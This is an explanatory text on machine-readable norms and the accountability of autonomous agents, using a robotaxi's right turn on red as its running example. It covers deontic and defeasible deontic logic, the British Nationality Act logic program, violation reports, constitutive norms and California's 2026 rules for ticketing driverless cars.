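# Machine-readable norms, violation reports and constitutive norms in the accountability of autonomous agents

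## Norms, permissions and what it takes to hold an agent to account

Machine-readable norms are rules of conduct written so that a computer program can reason with them. An autonomous agent (a program or robot that chooses its actions without a person approving each one) can check its conduct against these rules before or after it acts, and these checks can leave records. People mostly want the records when something has gone wrong, or someone suspects it has, and an auditor, a court or an injured person asks what the agent did and whether it was allowed to.

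Suppose an automated car turns right at a red light. Nobody is hurt, but a pedestrian who was standing at the corner complains a week later, and someone has to find out whether the car was allowed to turn. Under section 21453 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver facing a steady red light must stop and stay stopped, except that the driver may turn right after stopping unless a sign prohibits it. A driver who turns must yield to pedestrians in the adjacent crosswalk and to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard.

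Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a simplified version of this situation, which comes to four rules:

- The car must not proceed at a red light.
- The car may turn right at a red light if it is safe to do so.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- Moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe.

A program needs an explicit rule that turning right counts as proceeding, even though this seems obvious. Without that rule, nothing connects the permission to turn right with the prohibition on proceeding, so the program cannot identify the permission as an exception.

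### Three records of one turn

Suppose the car passed 80 centimetres from a rubbish bin at the kerb. The movement then counts as unsafe, so the permission does not apply. Turning right counts as proceeding, the light was red, and the prohibition stands: the turn was forbidden. This chain of facts and rules, ending in a verdict, is a derivation. An auditor who has it can see why the program classed the turn as forbidden and can check each step. (The formal version belongs to the next section.)

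A violation report is a stored record of a breach that the system has detected. Ideally it includes the time, the state of the surroundings, the norm that the agent broke and the other actions the agent could have taken. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, built such a system for a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. When no permissible move was left, the system stored the possible moves and the positions of all the characters, which was enough to reconstruct the situation later. For the car, the list of alternatives matters because it shows whether the car could have waited or had no lawful option left when it broke the rule.

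The remaining record is the trace of definitions, which shows how 80 centimetres came to count as "unsafe" and how a certain angle of the wheels came to count as "proceeding". With a threshold of half a metre instead of one, an equally valid derivation from the same sensor readings would have produced the verdict "permitted". The statute gives no distance in metres, so in a real car somebody, presumably an engineer, would have to choose one.

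The four rules in Neufeld's example also omit the Californian rule's duty to stop first, which is reasonable in an illustration that does not claim to transcribe any state's code. But under them, a car that rolled through the light without stopping, well clear of everything, would be classed as "permitted" even though it had broken section 21453. Encoded rules can also be too strict. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues point out in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a seminar held in 2025, that an agent's deviation from a computational policy may be defensible because the policy omitted something that the underlying informal policy allowed. A derivation therefore establishes what follows from the program's rules, but someone has to compare the encoded text with the law to determine whether those were the right rules.

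### The basic terms

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, or about what counts as what. Norms of conduct are not true or false in the way that "the light is red" is, as an explainer on the website AIhub notes. They concern what ought to happen, so a car that runs a red light breaks the rule but does not prove it false.

Regulative norms impose obligations or prohibitions, or grant permissions. An obligation requires an action or a result. For example, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that California's 2026 regulations require companies to ensure that their vehicles can leave a designated emergency area within two minutes of an instruction. A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, such as the ban on proceeding at a red light.

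Permission can be weak or strong. An action is weakly permitted when no norm in the system forbids it. If none of the car's rules mentions playing the radio at a red light, playing the radio is weakly permitted. Strong permission requires an explicit norm that makes an exception to a prohibition, as the right-turn rule does. The difference matters to somebody reading a log afterwards, because the word "permitted" alone could mean either. Somebody wrote the rule behind a strong permission and can defend it, but a weak permission shows only that the program found no prohibition, possibly because somebody forgot to encode one.

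The ban on proceeding is also a defeasible rule, meaning that its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule blocks it. Logicians call an obligation contrary-to-duty if it arises only because the agent has already violated another obligation. For example, a driver who breaks the duty not to hit a parked car must then stop and leave a name.

Constitutive norms have the form "in context c, x counts as y", where x is usually something concrete and y something more abstract. They supply the terms that regulative norms use. A fact that holds only because of such a norm is an institutional fact. A car's sensors can measure speed, wheel angle and distance, but they can't measure whether the car is "proceeding" or "unsafe". Its movement counts as "proceeding" or "unsafe" only because of a constitutive norm.

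A norm base is the set of norms in force and the priorities among them, stored separately from the agent's decision procedure. The four red-light rules would make a small norm base. If the car enters a jurisdiction that bans right turns on red, the operator can remove that permission without changing the driving software. A monitor compares events with the norm base and decides which norms the agent met or violated. A simple example is a red-light camera with software that checks whether a car stopped first. Two related components operate outside the agent. A normative supervisor is a reasoning module that checks a learning agent's actions and logs violations, like the one that checked the Pac-Man player. A policy engine decides whether each action an agent requests may go ahead, such as whether an office assistant program may send a certain file to a customer.

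Designers can also try to make violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation. A car whose motor cuts out whenever its camera detects a red light is regimented with respect to the ban on running red lights. For De Vos and colleagues, a basic question about any system that combines people and software is which policies to enforce through technical artefacts and which to leave to monitoring, sanctions and reputation.

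Regimentation is attractive where the rule is simple and the harm serious, but it can work badly in cases the rule's author did not foresee. The car with the automatic cut-out, for example, could not edge forward to let an ambulance past. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey the norms of its environment, and one of the four types of intentional violation they distinguish is the justified exception. Such an agent needs better records than a regimented one, because somebody will have to judge afterwards whether the exception was justified. Regimentation can also make a badly drafted rule harder to detect, because no violation report is written where no breach can occur, and the only sign of the problem may be a car that sits still.

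### Why a learned policy does not come with these records

Developers train many autonomous agents with reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually learns a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. In a common variant, the agent estimates the total future reward from each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Developers can discourage a forbidden action by penalising it during training.

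Suppose such a car estimates a value of 7.2 for turning right and 6.9 for waiting, so it turns. Both numbers combine the time saved, the risk of a collision and any penalty for running the light. An engineer therefore cannot tell from them whether the car turned because an exception applied or because the penalty was too small to outweigh the delay. Storing both numbers for every moment of the drive would not provide a derivation of the decision.

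Good behaviour does not show that an agent has been given a norm. One of the Pac-Man players that Neufeld and colleagues trained learned to avoid all ghosts, because its training did not distinguish the dangerous ones from those it could eat for points. Over 1,000 games, it ate an average of 0.007 blue ghosts and 0.06 orange ghosts per game. An observer might have concluded that it had a rule against eating ghosts, but nobody had given it one.

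The same paper lists further difficulties with putting norms into the training itself. Learned policies do not easily capture exceptions, conflicts between norms of different priority or contrary-to-duty obligations, and the policy must be retrained from scratch whenever the norms change. The paper instead proposes an external norm base and a reasoner that consults it. This makes the check on an action inspectable, but it does not explain why the learned part of the agent preferred that action to other permissible ones, so even a supervised agent remains partly opaque.

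### Accountability and transparency

Records can help hold an agent to account, but they do not make it accountable by themselves. People also use the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. A narrow definition is more useful here. The standard one comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens.

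Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must first explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may then question whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, it judges the conduct, and that judgement can have consequences for the actor.

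Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens includes it because, without it, being held to account would be no different from volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences", since an ombudsman may get people redress without any formal power to punish. The consequences may also come from someone other than the forum that asked the questions.

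Transparency is narrower than accountability because it makes information available without requiring anyone in particular to read it, question it or act on it. Bovens counts it only as a prerequisite of accountability. Jonathan Fox, whose work on public institutions Cranefield and Oren summarise, similarly concluded from the empirical literature that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. Fox distinguishes the capacities to give access to information, to demand explanations, and to sanction or compensate. An institution that only releases existing information offers "opaque" transparency. Once outsiders can demand answers, new information comes out and soft accountability begins. It becomes hard accountability when sanctions or compensation are also available. On this account, publishing every log from a car company's fleet would be the easiest part of holding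 the company to account.

Bovens also separates accountability from control. Orders, incentives and regulations can direct conduct in advance without anyone explaining anything to a forum. A machine-readable norm base that filters a car's actions is control in this sense, and so is regimentation. Both can prevent harm, but they don't make anyone answerable for the harm they fail to prevent.

The definition does not fit a car well, because a car has no career or money to lose as a consequence. The usual solution is to treat a company or a person as the actor who owes the explanation, and the machine's records as evidence for it. Cranefield and Oren explore the alternative, discussed in a later section, in which software agents themselves give and demand accounts. They also point out that an agent must decide what information to preserve before anyone asks for it, which is true under either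 approach.

### What an inquiry has to find out

The chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen's description of accountability, which includes establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and having some capacity to sanction. His description and Bovens's definition, applied to an agent that runs on written rules, together amount to roughly five questions.

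- **What happened?** For the car: the colour of the light, whether it stopped, its path, and who and what was nearby.
- **Which rules were in force?** Rules vary by place and change over time. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, describe a patient registered with a clinic in one state who wants a vaccination in another, while eligibility policies may change frequently. An inquiry into a refusal would need the text that applied on that day in that place.
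- **What did the facts count as?** The patient asks for early vaccination because he looks after a vulnerable relative, and somebody has to decide whether that makes him eligible. For the car, it is the question of the metre.
- **Who set the rules?** This covers the legislature that wrote the statute and also whoever encoded it and chose the thresholds.
- **Who answers?** Some person or organisation has to give the explanation and bear the consequences.

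The three records help with the first three questions to differing degrees. A violation report supplies the facts as the agent's sensors registered them, but only if the monitor detected a breach. A derivation identifies the rules that the program applied, and a trace of constitutive norms covers the classification. The name of the person who chose one metre may be missing from all three records unless someone deliberately stored it.

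Finding that person can be hard for reasons that predate software. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding responsible the organisation, its head, any member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers the individual approach the most adequate morally, but a forum that holds the organisation responsible does not have to identify the individuals.

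The opposite difficulty, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that different forums want different things. A court would check whether the right turn complied with the statute, while a regulator might care more about whether the whole fleet makes the same turn. The same log may be enough for one and nearly useless to the other.

California recently had to decide who is accountable when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In 2025, police in San Bruno watched a driverless Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. Both the facts and the rule were clear, but the police could not write a ticket because state law required them to issue it to a licensed person. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), the state closed this gap with regulations that took effect on July 1, 2026. Police can now issue a "notice of AV noncompliance"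 to the manufacturer, and the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the incident. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its operating permit, according to the statement that Jacobs quotes. In Bovens's terms, the manufacturer is the actor and the department is the forum, and the state holds the organisation as a whole accountable.

The department does impose consequences. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways after several incidents, on the stated ground that they pose an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. That the vehicles count as an imminent hazard is also an institutional fact, and much of any challenge to the ban will depend on how the department reached that classification from the incidents.

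## Rules in logic and proofs as explanations, 1951 to 2013

The derivation for the right turn on red ended in the word "forbidden". Before 1951, formal logic had few tools for reasoning with that word, apart from a logic of duty that the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally attempted in 1926. The modern study of such reasoning begins with *Deontic Logic*, a fifteen-page article that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951 and revised in 1957. "Deontic" comes from the Greek for what is binding, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, the English philosopher C. D. Broad suggested the term to von Wright.

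Von Wright built on a resemblance between duty and necessity. Something is necessary if its opposite is impossible, so logicians need only one of those notions to define the other. He did the same for norms and left only "permitted" undefined. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted (his example, which *The Logic of Morality* quotes, is theft), and it is obligatory if omitting it is forbidden. With P for permitted, F for forbidden, O for obligatory and ¬ for "not":

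- F p means ¬P p
- O p means F ¬p, which is the same as ¬P ¬p

These definitions make "permitted" equivalent to "not forbidden". This covers weak permission but gives no way to express a strong permission, such as permission to turn right on red. Logicians took decades to fix this. Meanwhile, the best-known early attempt to run a statute on a computer used no deontic logic.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

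In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) described the result in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. Other people had already tried to automate legal rules. TAXMAN, a 1970s program, applied American corporate tax law, and the LEGOL project had designed a computer language for legislation. In *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, Tiscornia (1995) still counted the work at Imperial College London as the first and best known of its kind.

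The team used Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of rules of the form "A if B and C". Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and a parent was then a citizen or settled there. Written as a Prolog rule, this is roughly "x acquires citizenship on day d under section 1(1) if x was born in the United Kingdom on day d, d is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and x has a parent who qualifies on day d". Other rules define who counts as a parent and which parents qualify.

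Prolog works backwards through such rules. To establish a conclusion, it finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions, using other rules, stored facts, a calculation or an answer from the user. When it succeeds, the rules and answers it used form a proof.

The paper's main example is a boy called Peter, and the question is whether he was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompted the user for his date and place of birth and then for his father's name. At that point the user could type "why" and see what the name was for: a father is a parent, a parent who was a citizen on Peter's date of birth qualifies, and a child with a qualifying parent acquires citizenship. Once the program had confirmed that Peter was a citizen, the user could type "how". It then displayed the rule behind the answer and the four conditions it had established:

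1. Peter was alive on 16 January 1984.
2. He had acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983 under section 1(1).
3. The first of those dates was not earlier than the second.
4. He had not lost his citizenship in between.

Typing "how 2" showed the proof that he had acquired citizenship, and the user could keep asking about steps in this way until they reached the answers they had typed in themselves.

Somebody who asks why Peter is a citizen therefore gets the proof itself as the answer. Nobody had to write a separate explanation, which might no longer match the calculation after a few changes to the law. The proof could not differ from the calculation in this way.

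The proof still depends on the user's answers, however, and some of those were legal conclusions. The user had to confirm, for example, that Peter's father had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. Where the British Nationality Act uses a vague phrase like "good character", the team assumed that it applied and gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, a 2022 assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms with authority, so an answer that rests on the user's own reading may be wrong in law. An auditor would want to know who entered each answer and on what basis.

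It was also a small demonstration. By December 1983 about 150 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. They chose the Act because it was fairly self-contained and, in summer 1983, had no case law yet.

### Proof by failing to prove

The most instructive problem came from section 1(2), under which a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown".

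In Prolog, "not Q" means that every attempt to prove Q has failed, which logicians call negation as failure. This works well for exceptions if the program has a complete list of them, because anyone who can't be shown to fall under an exception is treated as falling outside it. But it gives the wrong result when nobody knows who the baby's parents are. The program finds no qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. That counts as showing the contrary, so the baby is denied citizenship, even though Parliament wanted to protect such children. The team fixed this by treating the contrary as shown only after somebody had identified both parents and neither qualified.

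Even under the repaired rule, the program has to withdraw its earlier conclusion if somebody identifies the parents years later and neither was a citizen or settled in the country. The Act makes no provision for this, which suggests that its drafters did not anticipate it. Reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion is called non-monotonic. It allows a proof from 1984 and a proof from 1990 to have opposite conclusions about the same child without an error in either. A proof kept as a record is therefore hard to assess without the facts and rules that the program had at the time.

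The Act was also an easy case because it consists almost entirely of definitions, or constitutive norms. Nobody can break section 1(1), because it doesn't require or forbid anything. By contrast, a program that reports a driver for running a red light must represent both that the car must not proceed and that it is proceeding.

### Duties that somebody has already broken

The obvious way to write the ban in ordinary logic, "if the light is red, the car does not proceed", fails when a car runs the light. The facts then contradict the rule, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could derive that the light was green. Sergot and colleagues' version of Prolog would not have accepted the rule, because it did not allow rules with negative conclusions.

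Deontic logic handles this first step well. The rule becomes "if the light is red, O ¬proceed", where O means "it is obligatory that". If the car proceeds on red, the program holds both "O ¬proceed" and "proceed". These do not contradict each other, because the logic has no principle for deriving "p is true" from "p is obligatory". A violation is the combination of O p and ¬p, which a monitor can search for.

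Trouble starts with the question of what the agent should do next. The textbook system, which grew out of von Wright's work, is called standard deontic logic. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, list its principles, of which two matter here:

- If O(p → q) and O p, then O q. A duty to make sure that q holds if p does, together with a duty to bring about p, yields a duty to bring about q.
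- If O p, then not O ¬p. Duties never conflict.

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that these principles cannot cope with. It takes four sentences.

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O go.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them so in advance: O(go → tell).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming: ¬go → O ¬tell.
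4. He does not go: ¬go.

The story is ordinary, but the system derives a contradiction from it. O go and O(go → tell) together imply O tell. Since Jones stays at home, the third sentence implies O ¬tell. So Jones both ought to tell them and ought not to, which the second principle rules out.

Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. If the third becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), to match the form of the second, it follows trivially from O go. If the second instead becomes go → O tell, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because in classical logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. Either way, the rewritten sentence adds no information to the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) describes the same pattern across many systems, in which the set is either inconsistent or its sentences are no longer independent. It lists five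 families of proposed solutions, which suggests the puzzle isn't settled.

This matters for accountability. The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the law contains many of these, such as duties to pay a fine, report an accident or repair damage. A monitor built on standard deontic logic would work as long as everyone complied, but could break down at the first violation that triggers a follow-up duty.

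Hatschka and colleagues also discuss a scenario that shows why such duties must stay separate from exceptions. A holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. An inland owner with a white fence has broken the first rule but followed the second, while an owner by the sea can have a fence of any colour without breaking a rule. A system that treated the requirement for a white fence as another exception would find the inland owner compliant and would not log the violation.

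### Defeasible deontic logic

A logic for machine-readable norms has to represent violations, follow-up duties, exceptions and explicit permissions, and reasoning in it has to be fast. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) presents a logic that meets these requirements. A journal version followed in 2013, and Neufeld and colleagues later used the logic to supervise their Pac-Man-playing agent.

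A norm base in this logic, together with the facts of a case, is called a defeasible theory. It contains:

- **Facts**, such as "red".
- **Constitutive rules**, which carry the subscript C. Their conclusions are further facts.
- **Regulative rules**, with the subscript O. The rule a ⇒O b means that b is obligatory when a holds.
- **A superiority relation**, written >, which records which rule wins when two conflict.

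Rules also differ in strength. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something blocks it. A defeater (⇝) can block another rule's conclusion but can't establish one of its own.

Governatori and colleagues explain the purpose of defeaters with a norm that bans U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. Suppose an engineer can use only obligations and writes the exception as "if there is a sign, a U-turn is obligatory". If that rule is stronger than the ban, every driver at the sign must make a U-turn. If neither rule is ranked above the other, neither the ban nor the obligation follows. The U-turn is then permitted only weakly, as if no sign had explicitly permitted it. A defeater gives the intended result by cancelling the ban at the sign while leaving the driver free to go straight on.

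Any unranked conflict between rules deserves an auditor's attention. In another of the paper's examples, vehicles must stay out of a park but must enter it in an emergency. If neither rule is ranked above the other, an ambulance is permitted either to enter or to stay out. In a log that records only verdicts, this gap in the drafting would look like a decision to let the driver choose.

The central definition is the condition for proving an obligation. A program may conclude that p is obligatory if both of the following hold:

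1. Some strict or defeasible regulative rule for p is applicable, meaning that all its conditions hold.
2. Every regulative rule for ¬p either has a condition that fails or loses to a stronger applicable rule for p. If the opposing rule is a defeater, the stronger rule must itself be strict or defeasible, since one permission cannot defeat another.

Neufeld and colleagues compare this to a three-phase argument in which somebody makes a case, opponents raise every objection they can, and the case survives only if there is a reply to each objection. Under the full definition, an obligation also stands if it is among the initial facts.

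Logicians write +∂O p when the program has proved that p is obligatory and −∂O p when it has established that no such proof exists. Because −∂O p records a completed search, it is more informative than a missing log entry. In rare cases the program can establish neither, for instance when the only rule for an obligation has that same obligation as its condition.

Governatori and colleagues prove that the system can't collapse in the way that standard deontic logic does. If the ranking contains no cycles and the facts include no conflicting duties or permissions, no theory proves that the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden. In Chisholm's story, the rules are ⇒O go (with no condition), go ⇒O tell, and ¬go ⇒O ¬tell, and the one fact is ¬go. The duty to go follows, and Jones has violated it. The rule requiring him to tell the neighbours doesn't apply because he isn't going, so the duty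 not to tell them follows without conflict. The logic avoids the conflict because it does not treat Jones's duty to go as if he had gone. A violation report needs this distinction, though some philosophers would probably say that it sidesteps the puzzle.

### When a penalty counts as compliance

The same paper has a shorthand for follow-up duties. The formula a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that, if the agent violates a, b becomes obligatory instead. In the paper's example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay it with 5 per cent interest, or else with 10 per cent. A customer who pays late with 10 per cent interest has violated two rules if the contract is encoded as three separate rules. If it is encoded as a single chain, she has complied, though to a lower degree than if she had paid on time. Governatori and colleagues prefer the chain because they think the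 law would treat her as compliant.

That seems right for an invoice, but they encode section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act in the same way: no credit business without a licence ⊗ 2,000 civil penalty units. On this reading, someone who lends money without a licence and pays the penalty has complied with the norm to a lower degree. A regulator would be unlikely to agree, especially since the section also provides for up to two years in prison.

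The full derivation is safer to rely on than the summary. To reach the second item in a chain, the program must first prove the original duty and find that it was violated. An auditor who has the derivation can therefore see the violation, even if the one-word summary is "compliant".

### How the computation stays fast

An autonomous car at a junction can't wait long for a proof. Prolog sometimes runs into infinite loops, and Sergot and colleagues noted that programs that reason with full classical logic are much slower than Prolog. Defeasible deontic logic gives up some expressive power for speed. The time it needs to compute every conclusion grows in proportion to the size of the theory.

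The algorithm simplifies the theory by taking a settled fact, removing it from the conditions of every rule that needs it, and deleting every rule that needs its opposite. When a rule has no conditions left and no remaining rule can defeat it, its conclusion is settled too. The process repeats until nothing changes.

This version of the logic, however, has no variables, so the engineer or a program has to write a separate rule for each object and position, where Sergot and colleagues could write one rule about any person x. Neufeld and colleagues found it quicker to generate only the constitutive rules relevant to the current moment of the game than to load them all at once.

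### The red light, worked through

Three rules are enough for the right turn:

- The ban: red ⇒O ¬proceed
- The definition: turn_right →C proceed
- The exception: red, turn_right, safe ⇝O proceed

The definition is strict because turning right always counts as proceeding. The exception is a defeater, so it can cancel the ban without obliging anyone to turn.

To check an action, the program adds it to the facts as if the car were already doing it, and then looks for a violation. Here the action is turn_right. First take the case in which "safe" is also among the facts. (How a car gets from distances in metres to the word "safe" is a matter of constitutive norms, which the next section takes up.) A user who asked about the turn would read something like this:

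1. The light is red.
2. The action under review is a right turn.
3. The turn is safe.
4. Turning right counts as proceeding, so the car would proceed. (Definition)
5. At a red light a car must not proceed, unless an exception applies. (Ban)
6. An exception applies: a car may turn right at a red light if the turn is safe. (Exception, from lines 1, 2 and 3)
7. No stronger rule restores the ban.
8. **The turn is permitted, under the exception for safe right turns.**

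In the notation, the program has established −∂O ¬proceed. Nobody had to rank the exception above the ban, because a defeater blocks a rule unless the norm base contains a rule for the blocked conclusion that is stronger than the defeater.

Now remove "safe" from the facts and leave everything else as it was:

1. The light is red.
2. The action under review is a right turn.
3. Turning right counts as proceeding, so the car would proceed. (Definition)
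4. At a red light a car must not proceed, unless an exception applies. (Ban)
5. The exception for right turns requires a safe turn. Nothing establishes that this turn is safe, so the exception does not apply.
6. No other rule opposes the ban, so the car must not proceed.
7. The car would proceed (line 3) although it must not (line 6).
8. **The turn is forbidden.**

This time the program has proved +∂O ¬proceed, and "proceed" is also true. That is the pattern of a violation.

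Line 5, "Nothing establishes that this turn is safe", is true of the car that passed 80 centimetres from a rubbish bin, and it would be equally true if a sensor had failed on an empty street. The derivation is the same in both cases. Missing information leads to the stricter verdict here, whereas it led to the more generous one for the abandoned baby. Each result comes from how somebody wrote the rule.

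To account for a sign that prohibits turns on red, an engineer can add the rule red, no_turn_sign ⇒O ¬proceed and rank it above the exception. The three existing rules do not change. When the sign is present, even a safe turn is forbidden, and the new derivation includes the sign as a fact.

Adding the action to the facts also matters. Neufeld instead has the theorem prover try to prove that the action itself is forbidden. The three rules above can never prove this of turn_right, because none of them has a conclusion about turning. An engineer could add a rule that whoever must not proceed must not turn right. But if turn_right is not among the facts, the exception lacks one of its conditions and never applies, so the program would forbid every right turn on red, even a safe one. This mistake would be hard to find by reading the rules, because it would be in how the program queried them.

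A log that kept only the symbols would not distinguish weak from strong permission. At a green light, the program would also establish −∂O ¬proceed, because the ban does not apply. But SPINdle, the theorem prover that Neufeld and colleagues use, records whether each rule applied, was discarded or was defeated by another rule, so saving these records would preserve the distinction.

### Why the turn was permitted and why the car turned

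These derivations explain why the turn was permitted or forbidden, but not why the car turned. Waiting at the light passes the same check, because when "wait" replaces "turn_right" among the facts, the ban stands and the car obeys it. The norm base therefore supports a proof of compliance for either action, though the car took only one. An agent like Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man player makes that choice using its learned value estimates.

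An engineer could produce the first derivation even for a car that had no norm base on board, by running the three rules the next day on a recording of the light, the car's movement and its surroundings. The proof that the turn was lawful would be correct, but it would contain no information about how the car had decided.

This may be all a traffic court needs, because the lawfulness of a turn usually doesn't depend on the driver's reasons. It is less satisfactory when the complaint is about a pattern of choices. If a robotaxi company's cars lawfully decline pick-ups, mostly in one neighbourhood, each refusal can have a valid derivation. A regulator who wants to know why the cars avoid the neighbourhood would have to examine how the agent ranks its permitted options.

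If the program has proved that every action but one was forbidden, and the agent can only take actions that pass the check, then the proofs together explain what the agent did. The second condition depends on how the agent is built, and someone has to verify it separately.

The question hardly arises for Peter's citizenship, because the program that classified him had no choices to make and its proof covers everything it did. The Nationality Act does contain a few real choices, though. Under section 3(4), the Home Secretary may treat a twelve-month limit as six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues added a rule for this with the extra condition that the Home Secretary has decided to do so. A user who typed "how" could follow the proof down to that decision but would find no reasons for it. In the derivations for the car, the line "the action under review is a right turn" likewise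 records a choice without the reasons for it.

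## Constitutive norms and the record of what counted as what, 1995 to 2019

In the derivations for the right turn on red, "safe" was either listed as a fact or missing, and no rule determined which. Somebody has to write a rule that determines whether a given distance in metres counts as safe, and philosophers had a theory of such rules before programmers had much use for one.

### Searle's formula

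The American philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate an activity from rules that create one. Table manners regulate eating, which people would do anyway, whereas chess could not exist without its rules. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he gave rules that create an activity the form "X counts as Y in C", where Y is a status.

Smit and Buekens (2023) use the example of a president, who holds office because the country's governing institution recognises him or her, not because of any physical property. Searle uses the term "status functions" because a status usually brings a function. For example, a banknote can settle a debt, which a mere piece of paper can't. He contrasts these institutional facts with "brute facts", such as the size of the paper, which hold without any institution.

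Some constitutive rules only classify, while others seem to create something. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* gives "bikes count as vehicles" as an example of classification. Raising a hand at an auction, by contrast, creates a bid. An auditor can check a bicycle's classification at any time, but to check the bid she needs to know when the hand went up and whether the auction was open.

Roversi defends the idea of constitutive rules but denies that they must have the form "X counts as Y". The rule that bishops move diagonally, for example, helps make chess possible but takes some effort to restate in that form. The form is still convenient for a monitor because it separates what a sensor can register from what a norm refers to.

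### Who can make it count

Marek Sergot, who co-wrote the British Nationality Act program, and the philosopher Andrew Jones developed a logic of "counts as" in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). It deals with how the same act can have different results depending on who performs it. *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (2012), by Jones, Artikis and Pitt, lists everyday cases: certain officials can marry two people, validate a will, appoint somebody to a post or change a law, but the same acts have no such effect when anyone else performs them.

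Power of this sort is different from permission. A registrar whose employer has told her not to conduct weddings this week may still have the power to marry a couple. If she does, she has broken a rule, but the couple are married. A log entry that she was "not permitted" to act would therefore not establish whether her act took effect. Artikis and Sergot later wrote executable specifications that keep power, permission and obligation separate, intended for systems in which agents belong to parties with competing interests and nobody can inspect an agent's internal state.

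Not every act that depends on an institution involves a power. Theft presupposes ownership, which is an institutional concept, but *Legal Power* points out that nobody has the legal power to steal.

Jones and Sergot write A ⇒s B for "in institution s, A counts as B". Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, summarise the principles that govern it:

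- If A counts as B and A also counts as C, then A counts as "B and C".
- If A counts as B and C also counts as B, then "A or C" counts as B.
- If A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C.

A second symbol, Ds, marks what the institution s recognises. If A ⇒s B, then Ds(A ⊃ B), where ⊃ is the ordinary "if … then". So an auction house that recognises that a bidder raised her hand must also recognise that she made a bid. Each institution has its own Ds, since a church can recognise a couple as married when the state does not.

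Critics thought the logic too rigid. According to Boella and van der Torre, Gelati and colleagues objected that its conclusions allow no exceptions, although someone who raises a hand at an auction to scratch his head has not made a bid. Artosi and colleagues objected to the principle that if A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C. Under that principle, if passing within a metre of something counts as unsafe driving, and unsafe driving counts as negligence, then passing 80 centimetres from a bin counts as negligence, which few courts would accept. Defeasible deontic logic, which the red-light derivations use, avoids this if the engineer writes the doubtful step as a rule with exceptions.

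### Fences and property

Boella and van der Torre extend a framework they published in 2004 to combine constitutive and regulative norms in a single model. They treat the normative system metaphorically as an agent whose goals are the regulative norms and whose beliefs are the constitutive norms. They stress that these "beliefs" are public and exist only because people collectively accept them. A fact p counts as q in context C if the belief rules yield q from p and C together.

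Their running example is a society in which nobody may enter a fenced field, except that anyone may enter one beside a river. The drafters could write this in two ways:

1. Entering a fenced field is forbidden. Entering a fenced field beside a river is permitted.
2. A fenced field counts as property, but a fenced field beside a river does not. Entering property is forbidden.

Boella and van der Torre sketch a proof that the two versions produce the same violations in the same circumstances. A log of violations would be the same under either, but the explanations would differ. Under the first version, a walker in a riverside field has a strong permission, whereas under the second the ban never applied to her because the field was nobody's property. This difference might matter more to the owner than to the walker, because every other property rule, such as one on inheritance, would also stop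 applying to his field.

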